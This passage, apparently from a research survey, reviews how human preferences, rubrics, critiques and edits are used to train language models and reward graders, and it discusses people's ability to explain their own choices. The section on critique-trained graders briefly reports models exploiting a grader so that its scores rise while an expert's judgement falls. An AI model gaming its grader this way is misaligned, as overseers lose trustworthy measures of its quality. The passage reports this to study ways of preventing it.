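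People's choices can guard against criteria that distinguish texts but don't predict which one people prefer. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps a proposed criterion only if the preferred answers score higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. In its example, brevity may distinguish the answers in many pairs but belong to the preferred one only about half the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. The model produces about 13 criteria for each query, and it learned to include penalties as well as rewards without being specifically trained to.

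Other work on rubric evolution, in which a model repeatedly revises its own rubric, removes people altogether. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty rubric and tests each proposed criterion on pairs of answers. One model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't. If another model prefers the original, the criterion may be useful, or the edit may have damaged a good answer. The system therefore also writes a strong answer that doesn't meet the criterion, then edits it so that it does. It accepts the criterion only if the version that meets it is preferred in both pairs.

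In their example, the question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that an answer should check the options in at least two steps. Deleting the steps from a multi-step answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is clearly worse. But splitting the reasoning into two steps doesn't improve an answer that says 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, so the system rejects the criterion.

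Looking at answers also helped models spot bad criteria. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics themselves, and 91% of the time when it compared answers that followed them. A model can evidently recognise a problem in an answer that it overlooks in a rubric. Such comparisons can move a concept from the judging model into the rubric, but if the judge doesn't recognise the concept in the answers either, more rounds won't add it.

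### Dimensions that people can edit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model's reasons in a different way. The model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas or "emotional depth" for films, and judges which options have more of each. The software then finds the direction in a list of 4,096 numbers that best matches each dimension. All of these steps take place before anyone makes a choice.

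To learn what one person wants, the system looks only at differences along these dimensions. Suppose someone picks a film that scores 2 higher on emotional depth and 1 higher on humour than the alternative. From that choice, the system gives both dimensions some credit. It can then show the person its inferences and let them remove the one about humour. The person's weights θ are those that minimise

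−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term favours weights that predict the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards θ̄, the weights inferred from the person's edits. The third term helps most when data are scarce. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in how people weighted the features of chatbot answers, but estimates of an individual's weights from short histories of choices were hard to reproduce.

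Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and one with 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, a second could also keep or remove the system's inferences, and a third could change the strength of each inference. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices held out from training.

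| Change | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Further change when people kept or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Further change when people adjusted the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were significant, but the small loss on films was not. In both experiments, the discovered dimensions had the largest effect, before any edits. The edits usually helped, especially when the system had data on only a few choices.

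Random directions are a weak comparison, but the researchers also tried principal components, the unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The discovered dimensions predicted choices better than principal components on dilemmas, but only about equally well on films. The gain in accuracy on films therefore doesn't depend on the language model's reasons. Named dimensions still have an advantage, because people can't edit a direction that has no name.

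People also preferred summaries that reflected their edits, even in the film condition where the edits hadn't improved predictions, so their approval is poor evidence that the system models them accurately.

The edits can't fill a concept gap, because participants could change the weights of the ten dimensions but couldn't add another. Someone who avoids films in which a dog dies could only adjust "emotional depth". Fifteen dimensions also captured less of the variation among language models' answers (6%) than among dilemmas, films and wines (15% to 17%), and the researchers didn't run a test with people on the dimensions for answers.

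### When the proposer lacks the concept

All of these methods depend on a language model to put a concept into words. If the model also lacks the concept, it may never propose it, and a filter based on people's choices can select only from the principles already proposed.

A model can express a concept that has no name of its own by combining familiar words into a new description, such as "apologises before it explains". But something has to prompt the model to try that combination, and another model has to be able to apply the description.

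The best evidence on how much such methods miss comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026). They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in the ordinary course of events, for example by accepting a paper or voting for a story. For each of 42 tasks, they used four methods to discover criteria and trained a model to predict the judgements from scores on those criteria. They compared this model with one trained on the full text as well.

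The researchers measure accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For votes on short stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. The model with the full text reached 0.79, but this fell towards 0.73 as the researchers removed the influence of features unrelated to quality. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. When the two models picked different papers from a group as highly cited, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model.

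People's choices therefore contain information that the proposed criteria don't capture, and a network can learn some of it directly. This supports the first view's claim about flexible networks and counts against replacing choices with rubrics.

Spangher and colleagues considered whether a longer search would have closed the gap. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a share μ of the proposals in the last round were new, and that round improved accuracy by G, they put the value of everything not yet proposed at no more than about

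G · μ / (1 − μ).

If 10 of 200 proposals were new and the round added 0.01 to the AUC, the estimate is about 0.0005. It assumes that more valuable criteria tend to turn up earlier, so the researchers also calculated how valuable a single overlooked criterion would have to be to close the gap.

The estimate is useful for deciding when to stop searching, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about vocabulary. It covers only what the same proposers would find if they continued, so a concept that none of them would ever propose has no effect on μ.

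The gap may also have less to do with vocabulary than the doubt suggests. Two people examined texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and these were often clearly written, contained a twist or seemed novel. Those words are in every large language model's vocabulary, but a model may be unable to recognise novelty in a field if it hasn't been exposed to the field's other papers. The full model had trained on thousands of them. In these cases the model still has to ground the concept, and a better list of names wouldn't help it do that. Spangher and colleagues found that better prompts and stronger judges would narrow the gap only slightly.

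### Hiding a concept from the proposer

To test whether comparisons can yield a concept that the proposing model lacks, researchers need to know which concept it lacks. One candidate is sounding like a chatbot, a quality many readers now notice and dislike. Researchers could train two language models of the same size, one on text from before chatbots became common and the other on an equal amount of text that includes later writing. They would first check that the model trained only on earlier text can't explain or recognise the quality when asked.

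People would then compare replies to customer complaints without being told what to look for. Some pairs would differ mainly in chatbot-like phrasing, and others mainly in politeness, a concept both models have. Each model would get the same pairs and choices and propose criteria that might explain the choices. If the older model failed to propose politeness, it would be bad at proposing criteria, so its failure to propose chatbot-like phrasing would be little evidence that it lacks that concept.

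A separate, up-to-date model should apply the proposed criteria to new pairs, because a description could be good even if the model that wrote it can't apply it. The chatbot-like reply would be the longer and more formal one in half of these pairs, so that neither length nor formality could predict which reply is chatbot-like. With 200 pairs, correctly predicting 65% of people's choices would be more than four standard errors better than guessing. The researchers would also train a reward model, starting from the older language model, on the same choices without any written criteria.

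If the older model's criteria predicted the new choices, comparisons would have yielded a concept that the model interpreting them lacked, and the doubt about vocabulary would be much weaker. If only the newer model's criteria worked, the doubt would be justified, and the researchers could also test the species estimate because they would know how much the older model had missed. If the older model's criteria failed but its reward model succeeded, the reward model would have learned the concept from the choices without anyone putting it into words, so developers who replace a reward model with a rubric would lose that concept.

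## Do critiques and edits teach language models more than scores and choices?

An expert can score a story 62 out of 100 without giving reasons. In a critique the expert states the reasons, and in an edit the expert acts on them. Several experiments compare kinds of feedback on the same task, and in most of them verbal feedback helps, but there are two possible explanations. A critique such as "The ending is a cliché" may teach a model a concept it lacked, or the model may already know what a cliché is and learn only that clichés matter for this task.

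### Training a grader on an expert's critiques

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks where an expert can judge only a small share of a model's answers. A cheaper model, the grader, scores the rest. The danger is over-optimisation, where the model being trained finds answers that the grader overrates. The grader's scores then keep rising while the expert's would fall.

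In their training loop, the expert first writes critiques and scores for a sample of answers, and the grader learns from them. The model then trains against the grader's scores for a few hundred steps and writes new answers. The expert critiques some of these, the grader learns from the new critiques, and training continues.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. The grader was initially the same model as the one being trained. Stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stood in for the human expert, so the results show what a weaker model can learn from a stronger model's critiques, but not how well the loop would work with people.

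Ye and Benton measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(expert's score after training − score before) / (best achievable score − score before).

To find the best achievable score, each model was trained directly on the expert's scores. This took around 100,000 expert judgements and raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 80% of the gap on stories means gaining about 31 points.

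| What the grader had | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, small budget | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, large budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

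To write a rubric, the expert model read ten answers along with its own assessments and the grader's, and looked for systematic differences between the two sets of assessments. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and used the three that agreed best with the expert. Rewriting the rubrics after the first round hardly helped, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. So a list of criteria captured only part of what could be learned from the critiques.

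Which answers the expert had critiqued also mattered. The story-writer closed the whole gap when the researchers restarted its training with graders from the second and third rounds. It did not when they used the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories. This supports the claim, made about robots by advocates of corrections, that feedback is most useful when it concerns the agent's current mistakes.

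### A grader that learned only from scores

For the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores without the critiques, with as much data as in the large-budget version. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert on the latest stories, but the model began to exploit the grader within 200 steps, and the agreement soon collapsed. Graders trained on full critiques were much more robust.

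Another grader received only the critiques, without the scores, and recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as a grader that received both. It started from 3,000 critiques, while the scores-only grader started from 20,000 scores.

This is the study's strongest evidence that written feedback teaches more than numbers, but the graders also differed in how they produced their scores. The scores-only grader gave a number directly, whereas the others wrote an assessment first. Writing an assessment first may make any grader harder to fool, whatever feedback it learned from.

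To train the critiques-only grader, the researchers showed it an expert's critique, had it write its own assessment with this help, and then trained it to write the same assessment without help. The missing control would repeat this procedure with only the expert's score as help. If the resulting grader were also hard to exploit, the benefit would have come from writing an assessment, not from the expert's words. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) includes controls with a similar purpose, which keep the training pipeline but replace language labels with scalar rewards.

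The grading instructions already said that the expert values coherence and dislikes clichés and explicit philosophical musings. A grader with these instructions recovered only 8% of the gap on stories (first row of the table), so naming the concepts wasn't enough. The critiques added thousands of examples of how the expert applied those concepts. Of the four steps of repair, they probably helped the grader more with grounding and weighing than with identifying new concepts.

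### Verdicts, answers and step-by-step critiques

Math problems have right answers, which makes it easier to vary how much a comment reveals. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had stopped improving when trained on right-or-wrong scores. The model failed all four attempts at 29% of the training questions. They gave it one of three kinds of comment on its failed solutions and asked it to try again.

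| Comment | Successful revisions | Failed questions it then solved |
|---|---|---|
| The solution is incorrect | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The solution is incorrect, and this is the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

Telling the model the right answer helped no more than telling it that its solution was wrong. The model benefited from learning where its reasoning had failed, which fits the theoretical result that locating an error can save an agent a very long search. But a critique that redoes a calculation can reveal part of the solution, so some of the difference may come from help a demonstration would also have provided.

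A model that can fix an answer while reading a critique hasn't necessarily learned anything lasting. Zhang and colleagues address this with a training method called Critique-GRPO. It extends GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = its reward − the average reward in the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every reward and advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Critique-GRPO then has the model revise its answers using critiques and adds some revisions to the group. If one correct revision is added, the average reward becomes 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 8/9 and each failed answer gets −1/9. The model then learns to produce the revision from the question alone. The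 method puts extra weight on the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, where text feedback is available during training but not afterwards. One of their methods trains the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would have given after feedback. Another trains it to predict the feedback itself.

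Critique-GRPO's gains after training were much smaller than the gains when the model could see the critiques. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Scores only, GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Scores only, improved GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Scores and bare verdicts | 44.6% | 66.0% |
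| Scores and verdicts with the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Scores and step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

A bare verdict contains no more information than the score, yet training with verdicts produced over 40% of the gain that step-by-step critiques achieved over the better scores-only method. That part of the gain must come from the second attempt and how the method uses it. The content of the critiques added 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost three quarters of this difference came from two small competition tests, with about three more questions answered correctly on one and two more on the other.

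Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Revisions based on critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by only 0.6 points. Selecting the better revisions added another 0.7, and putting extra weight on their unlikely parts added another 3.1. The critiques led to good revisions, but the model needed a suitable training method to learn much from them.

### Reasons that people wrote

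*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with human critiques. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries wrote critiques of two to ten sentences on language models' answers. Other people then edited some of the answers to follow the critiques. The researchers trained one model to write similar critiques and another to revise answers. To test whether the critiques mattered, they trained a second reviser on the same edits without the critiques.

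| Answers | AlpacaEval (easy) | MT-Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Revised without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Revised with critiques | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

With critiques, the revised answers were worse on easy prompts and better on hard ones. The 1.9-point advantage on hard prompts could be due to chance, since each score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. Perhaps a reviser can learn from the edits alone what people usually want changed, which is enough for easy prompts, but has to know what is wrong with the particular answer for hard ones. However, the critiques in the test came from the trained model, not from a person with a particular complaint.

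In some early edits, people ignored the critiques and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers had these answers edited again and used the rejected edits as examples of what the reviser should avoid. The accepted edits therefore follow other people's critiques, so the data can't show whether an edit reveals something its author would have left out of a critique.

The same group used the critiques to train graders. In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned each critique into short principles with yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the code was readable. A grader then learned to predict the verdict for any answer and principle. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other graders, one trained on people's choices between the same answers and one trained only on whether each answer was helpful overall.

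| What the grader learned from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| One verdict on helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Principles from critiques | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Principles from critiques, but tested only on "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |

The reasons improved accuracy by 3.7 and 4.9 points over the overall verdict. In the third row, though, the researchers told the grader which principle to apply to each type of test question. When they always asked about accuracy of information, the grader lost all of its advantage on JudgeBench and almost half on RM-Bench. Much of the benefit therefore depended on someone specifying the relevant concept.

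The principles were also familiar. The most common were clarity, accuracy and relevance, which any large language model can discuss. To remove unreliable opinions, the researchers kept a principle only if the other people who critiqued the same answer mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million. This filter probably made the grader more accurate, but it also removed the personal or unusual concerns most likely to be new to the model.

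### What an edit adds to a choice

An edit is both a choice and a demonstration of a better answer. When the supervisor in the customer-service example deletes the sentence about not reading the manual, the two versions differ only in that sentence. Two separately written drafts would be more likely to differ in spurious features too, such as greeting or tone.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) compares critiques and edits with choices between answers. People marked passages they liked or disliked in answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the disliked passages were then edited one at a time. The researchers trained versions of the model on either pairs of original and edited answers or ordinary pairs of ranked answers. Four people then judged the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The paper concludes that feedback on passages followed by edits produces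 better training data than ordinary choices, for little extra effort. Because the feedback guided the edits, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same edits in different ways. A language model simulated users with hidden preferences about summaries and emails, such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. Thorough users corrected every fault, while partial users corrected a random selection each time. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit the trained model's answers, relative to the length of those answers.

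| How the model used the edits | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As choices | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| As both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, using the edits both ways worked far better than using them either way alone, so in that case the edits contained useful information that the choices did not. For emails, treating the edits only as choices worked at least as well.

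The theory partly explains this. When the model imitates edited texts, their remaining faults limit what it can learn. The theoretical guarantee allows for a shortfall proportional to

(1 − γ) · D,

where γ is the smallest chance that an edit produces the ideal text, and D is how far the original model's behaviour is from ideal. If γ is 0.9, a tenth of D remains in the formula, but if γ is 0.1, nine tenths remain, however many edits the model sees. The guarantee for learning from choices has no such term, since a partial edit is still an improvement, but it requires pairs that cover the differences that matter. Both guarantees assume that the model is able to represent the ideal behaviour.

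A language model can also put the preference behind an edit into words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that asks GPT-4 after each substantial edit what preference would explain it. CIPHER stores the explanation and adds it to the prompt when a similar document comes up. A simulated user with hidden preferences edited the results for 200 rounds. The table gives the total editing in tokens (short pieces of text).

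| What GPT-4 had in its prompt | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Five similar past edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Preferences inferred from past edits | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

All the information about the user in the third row came from edits, but it was much more useful when put into words, especially for emails. GPT-4 wrote those words, so they can't have introduced a concept it lacked. A phrase such as "bullet points" apparently made it easier to act on what the edits implied.

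The inferred preferences were often wrong. For summaries, out of the descriptions for five types of document, the inferred preference was closest to the right one only 48% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For paper abstracts, the user wanted a tweet-like style, emojis and "skillful foreshadowing". Three sampled inferences all mentioned emojis but not foreshadowing, and all added bullet points, which the user hadn't asked for. Seven human evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's over those based directly on past edits in 73% of pairs.

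### A new concept or a reminder of an old one

When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its own critiques, it reached an average of 68.1%, almost the same as the 68.3% in the earlier table. If critiques work by supplying missing concepts, they should help most when the critic knows something the learner doesn't. A model can't give itself a concept it lacks, so these critiques must have helped it apply what it already knew.

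In HelpSteer3, a model that critiqued and revised its own answers scored 84.6 on Arena Hard, slightly below the 85.0 it scored without revising. When the model trained on human critiques wrote the critiques and the original model still did the revising, the score was 85.4. That difference is too small to show that training on human critiques gave the critic a concept the original model lacked.

The critiques a judge prefers may not be the most useful ones. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for how often its critiques led to better answers. If three of five revisions beat the original answer, one ties and one is worse, the critique's utility is (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. A critic based on LLaMA-2-7B reached an average utility of 81% after this training, compared with 72% after training on which critiques a judge preferred.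 An untrained critic ten times its size also reached 72%. The small critic probably didn't know more than the large one, so it seems to have learned which faults were worth pointing out.

These results favour the explanation that critiques mainly tell a model which known concept to apply. But the tasks were a weak test of the other explanation, because stories, mathematics and general questions rarely involve concepts that are new to a large language model. The way researchers measure success can also hide a new concept. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised answers with and without a user's feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the problem less often, but in most settings a language-model judge preferred them. The judge may have lacked the user's concept or given it too little weight. Researchers who relied on the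 judge would have concluded that the feedback made the answers worse.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs some concepts that the model recognises and some that it doesn't. A company might have its own term, "branch-safe", for replies that promise only what the local branch can deliver without approval from head office. Before training, the researchers would check that the model can recognise a polite reply when asked, but can't tell from the term alone which replies are branch-safe. Staff would then give four kinds of feedback on the same replies: a score, a score with the name of the concept, a full critique, and an edit. The researchers would train a separate grader on each kind and have every grader write an assessment before giving a score, so that the graders differed only in the feedback they had learned from.

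Staff would also label a set of new replies, which the graders would judge without any feedback. If critiques only direct a model to concepts it already has, the name "polite" should help a grader judge politeness about as well as a full critique does, and critiques should help little with branch-safety. If critiques can supply a concept, those about branch-safety should enable the grader to recognise it in new replies, while the same number of scores, with or without the name, should leave the grader close to guessing. If edits worked as well as critiques, the model could have learned the concept without anyone explaining it.

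## Do people know what the agent is missing, and can they say it?

Staff who use the term "branch-safe" know what it means and can explain it, but someone who watches a robot crash into a table may be less sure what went wrong. All feedback relies on the person to some extent. Critiques and concept lessons rely on them most, because the person has to recognise what is missing and then describe or teach it.

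### Finding the cause of a failure

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, tested whether people can tell why a robot failed. In their example, a factory trains a robot to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes. The owner might blame the coffee table, the mug's position or the glass. To narrow this down, the software asks the owner for one demonstration. It then edits the robot's view of the scene, trying out changes to a list of concepts such as colour and shape, and solves this problem:

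minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |robot's action − owner's action| < ε at every step.

If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough for the robot to succeed, the owner is shown the robot succeeding with a ceramic mug. This is called a counterfactual demonstration. The owner then says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software makes a copy of the owner's demonstration for each material it knows and trains the robot on all the copies.

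In the experiment, 20 people each saw 12 failures in three simulated settings. The task was to move to a coloured goal in one setting, to unlock a door with a key in another, and to place objects on a table with a robot arm in the third. Something had changed since the robot's training; for example, an object had a different colour or a distracting object had been added. Participants first saw only the failed run and said which concept had caused the failure. Then they saw a counterfactual and answered again.

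People identified the cause significantly more often with the counterfactual in all three settings (p < 0.001 in each). The gain was largest in the arm setting, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. In a pilot study with the arm, none of the five people working without counterfactuals picked out the relevant concepts better than chance. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what affected the robot, and three listed too few. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they chose the goal's colour but not its shape. They could see that the goal was a pan and didn't imagine it being anything else.

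The paper calls the main experiment between-subject, but it describes the same people answering before and after the counterfactual. If the same people did answer twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

In some tasks the cause was that the goal had moved, but position wasn't on the list of concepts. The researchers warned participants that the list might be incomplete and let them answer "none", which was the correct answer in those tasks. This tests whether people can detect a gap in a list, but not whether they can say what is missing. The software also had no counterfactual to show in those tasks, which may have revealed the answer.

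Peng and colleagues measured the effect on later performance by retraining the robots on varied copies of a demonstration. They varied the right concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random one otherwise. More accurate diagnoses led to better performance on ten new tasks for each failure. However, the retraining used participants' error rates rather than their individual answers.

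People did fairly well on a different question, whether a change mattered for the goal they had been given. When the task required a blue object and the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one, they correctly rejected the change 79% of the time. In the other cases, a robot that followed their answers would have learned to ignore something important.

A user can know what they want without knowing why the robot failed. For example, a user can complain that a coffee cup is too close to them, but can't tell whether the robot has no feature for distance from the body or gives that feature too little weight. The user doesn't need to know which if the software can check whether its existing features cover the complaint, as FLEX does.

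### What people say when they can say anything

Researchers in many language experiments tell people what to describe, but in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021), Sumers, Ho and colleagues let them write whatever they liked. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but couldn't see the values. A second player, the teacher, could see the values and sent messages after each of ten rounds. The table covers 104 pairs of players. Some rounds contained more than one kind of comment.

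| Kind of comment | Example from the game | For the coffee robot | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | "That was bad" | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | "That's too close to me" | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | "You should have gone around me" | 6% |

Only descriptive comments name a feature directly. The artificial learners that use explicit rules turn each comment into an equation,

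sentiment ≈ f · w,

where f lists the features the comment refers to and w is the teacher's weights. Suppose a learner collects two pink objects and a yellow one, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of 17. Considering only colour, this gives 17 ≈ 2w_pink + w_yellow, which many weights satisfy. "I think Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16, gives −16 ≈ w_yellow. Praise in words therefore leaves much the same ambiguity as a score.

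Teachers adapted to their learners, starting with descriptions, moving to evaluations as the learners improved, and returning to descriptions when learners did badly in the sixth round. A robot with a concept gap would probably keep making the same mistake, so its user might keep giving descriptions. But the teachers in this game could see exactly which objects were valuable, and the relevant features had everyday names.

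### When words teach better than showing

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared messages with demonstrations in an earlier version of the game. Some teachers saw the same shapes and colours as the learner, while others saw only each object's value. The table gives the learners' average scores.

| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
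| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Players without a teacher also scored 59. Teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours wrote comments such as "top left corner is the best", which gave learners no information about the next round. Hiding the features didn't hurt demonstrations, because the teacher could collect valuable objects and leave the learner to work out what they had in common.

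Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, then varied the difficulty of the rule. In the simplest version, a single property such as colour determined whether an object was good, while harder rules combined colour, shape and whether the object was solid or hollow. Across 208 pairs, learners understood the rules better when taught in words, and the advantage grew with the rule's complexity. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from teachers again harmed teaching with words but not with demonstrations. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* reports a similar result for artificial agents, where demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

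These results support using critiques for complicated concepts that both parties can perceive. They don't show that demonstrations would help a robot with a concept gap. In the game, the learner could always see the colours, even when the teacher couldn't. With a concept gap, the teacher perceives something the learner can't, so the learner may be unable to work out what the demonstrated examples share.

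People also don't automatically demonstrate what a learner most needs to see. In the 2023 experiment with hidden features, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score. *Showing versus Doing* compared people doing a task with people trying to teach it. The teachers spent more of their time on coloured tiles, which the learner was unsure about, and revisited places more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). So people can tailor a demonstration to what a learner doesn't know, but they need some idea of what that is.

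### Can people report their own reasons?

People can feel sure of their reason for a judgement and still be wrong about it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a choice using theories about what usually causes such choices, so the explanation is right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

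*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) retells their best-known example, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

For the coffee robot, this suggests trusting some complaints more than others. A cup passing near someone's body is noticeable and a plausible reason for alarm. But a user put on edge by the motor's whine might say that the arm moves too fast. The robot would then slow down, but the user would still be unhappy.

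The argument is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people have misread the stockings experiment because they were wrong about what to expect introspection to reveal. Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the original article was cited constantly but no experimental programme had continued its work.

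*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from a large test. People made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people only lowered the correlations to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

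Morris and colleagues tested whether participants had only inferred their weights by remembering what they chose. They showed the choices to other people and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants knew something that observers couldn't infer from the choices. When 147 decision scientists predicted the correlation for homes, their average guess was only 0.44.

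This is good evidence that people can report weights. It is much weaker evidence about whether they can identify missing concepts, because the researchers supplied all nine attributes and people didn't have to think of any others.

In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found a much poorer match for food. After 27 choices involving nine attributes, only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. Guessing would give about 11%. But 27 choices may be too few to show reliably which of nine attributes matters most, so some of the mismatch may be error in the inferred ranking.

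### Reasons for preferring an answer

Wu tested the reasons people give for choosing between chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs. After some choices, they were shown the chosen answer on a new page and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. The table classifies the 200 reasons they gave after these swaps.

| What the person wrote | Share |
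|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the answer on the screen | 21% |
| Something too vague to tell | 35.5% |

One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer in which Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised that answer as specific and accurate.

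That 91% of swaps went unnoticed is weaker evidence against people's explanations than it sounds. Among the unnoticed cases where the reason was specific enough to trace, 62% of reasons still fitted the original choice. The experiment shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often they misreport their reasons for a choice they did make. Unlike these participants, annotators also often have both answers in front of them when they explain their choice. However, reasons given after unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer couldn't use either to filter them out. Over a third of all the reasons were also too vague to name a concept, even if they were sincere.

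People's choices aren't perfectly stable either, which limits how well any reason can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for strong initial preferences and 59% for slight ones. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference and each choice independently reflects it with probability p. Ignoring ties, two choices then agree with probability

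p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Even a perfect description of what someone prefers would therefore match only about 80% of their individual choices.

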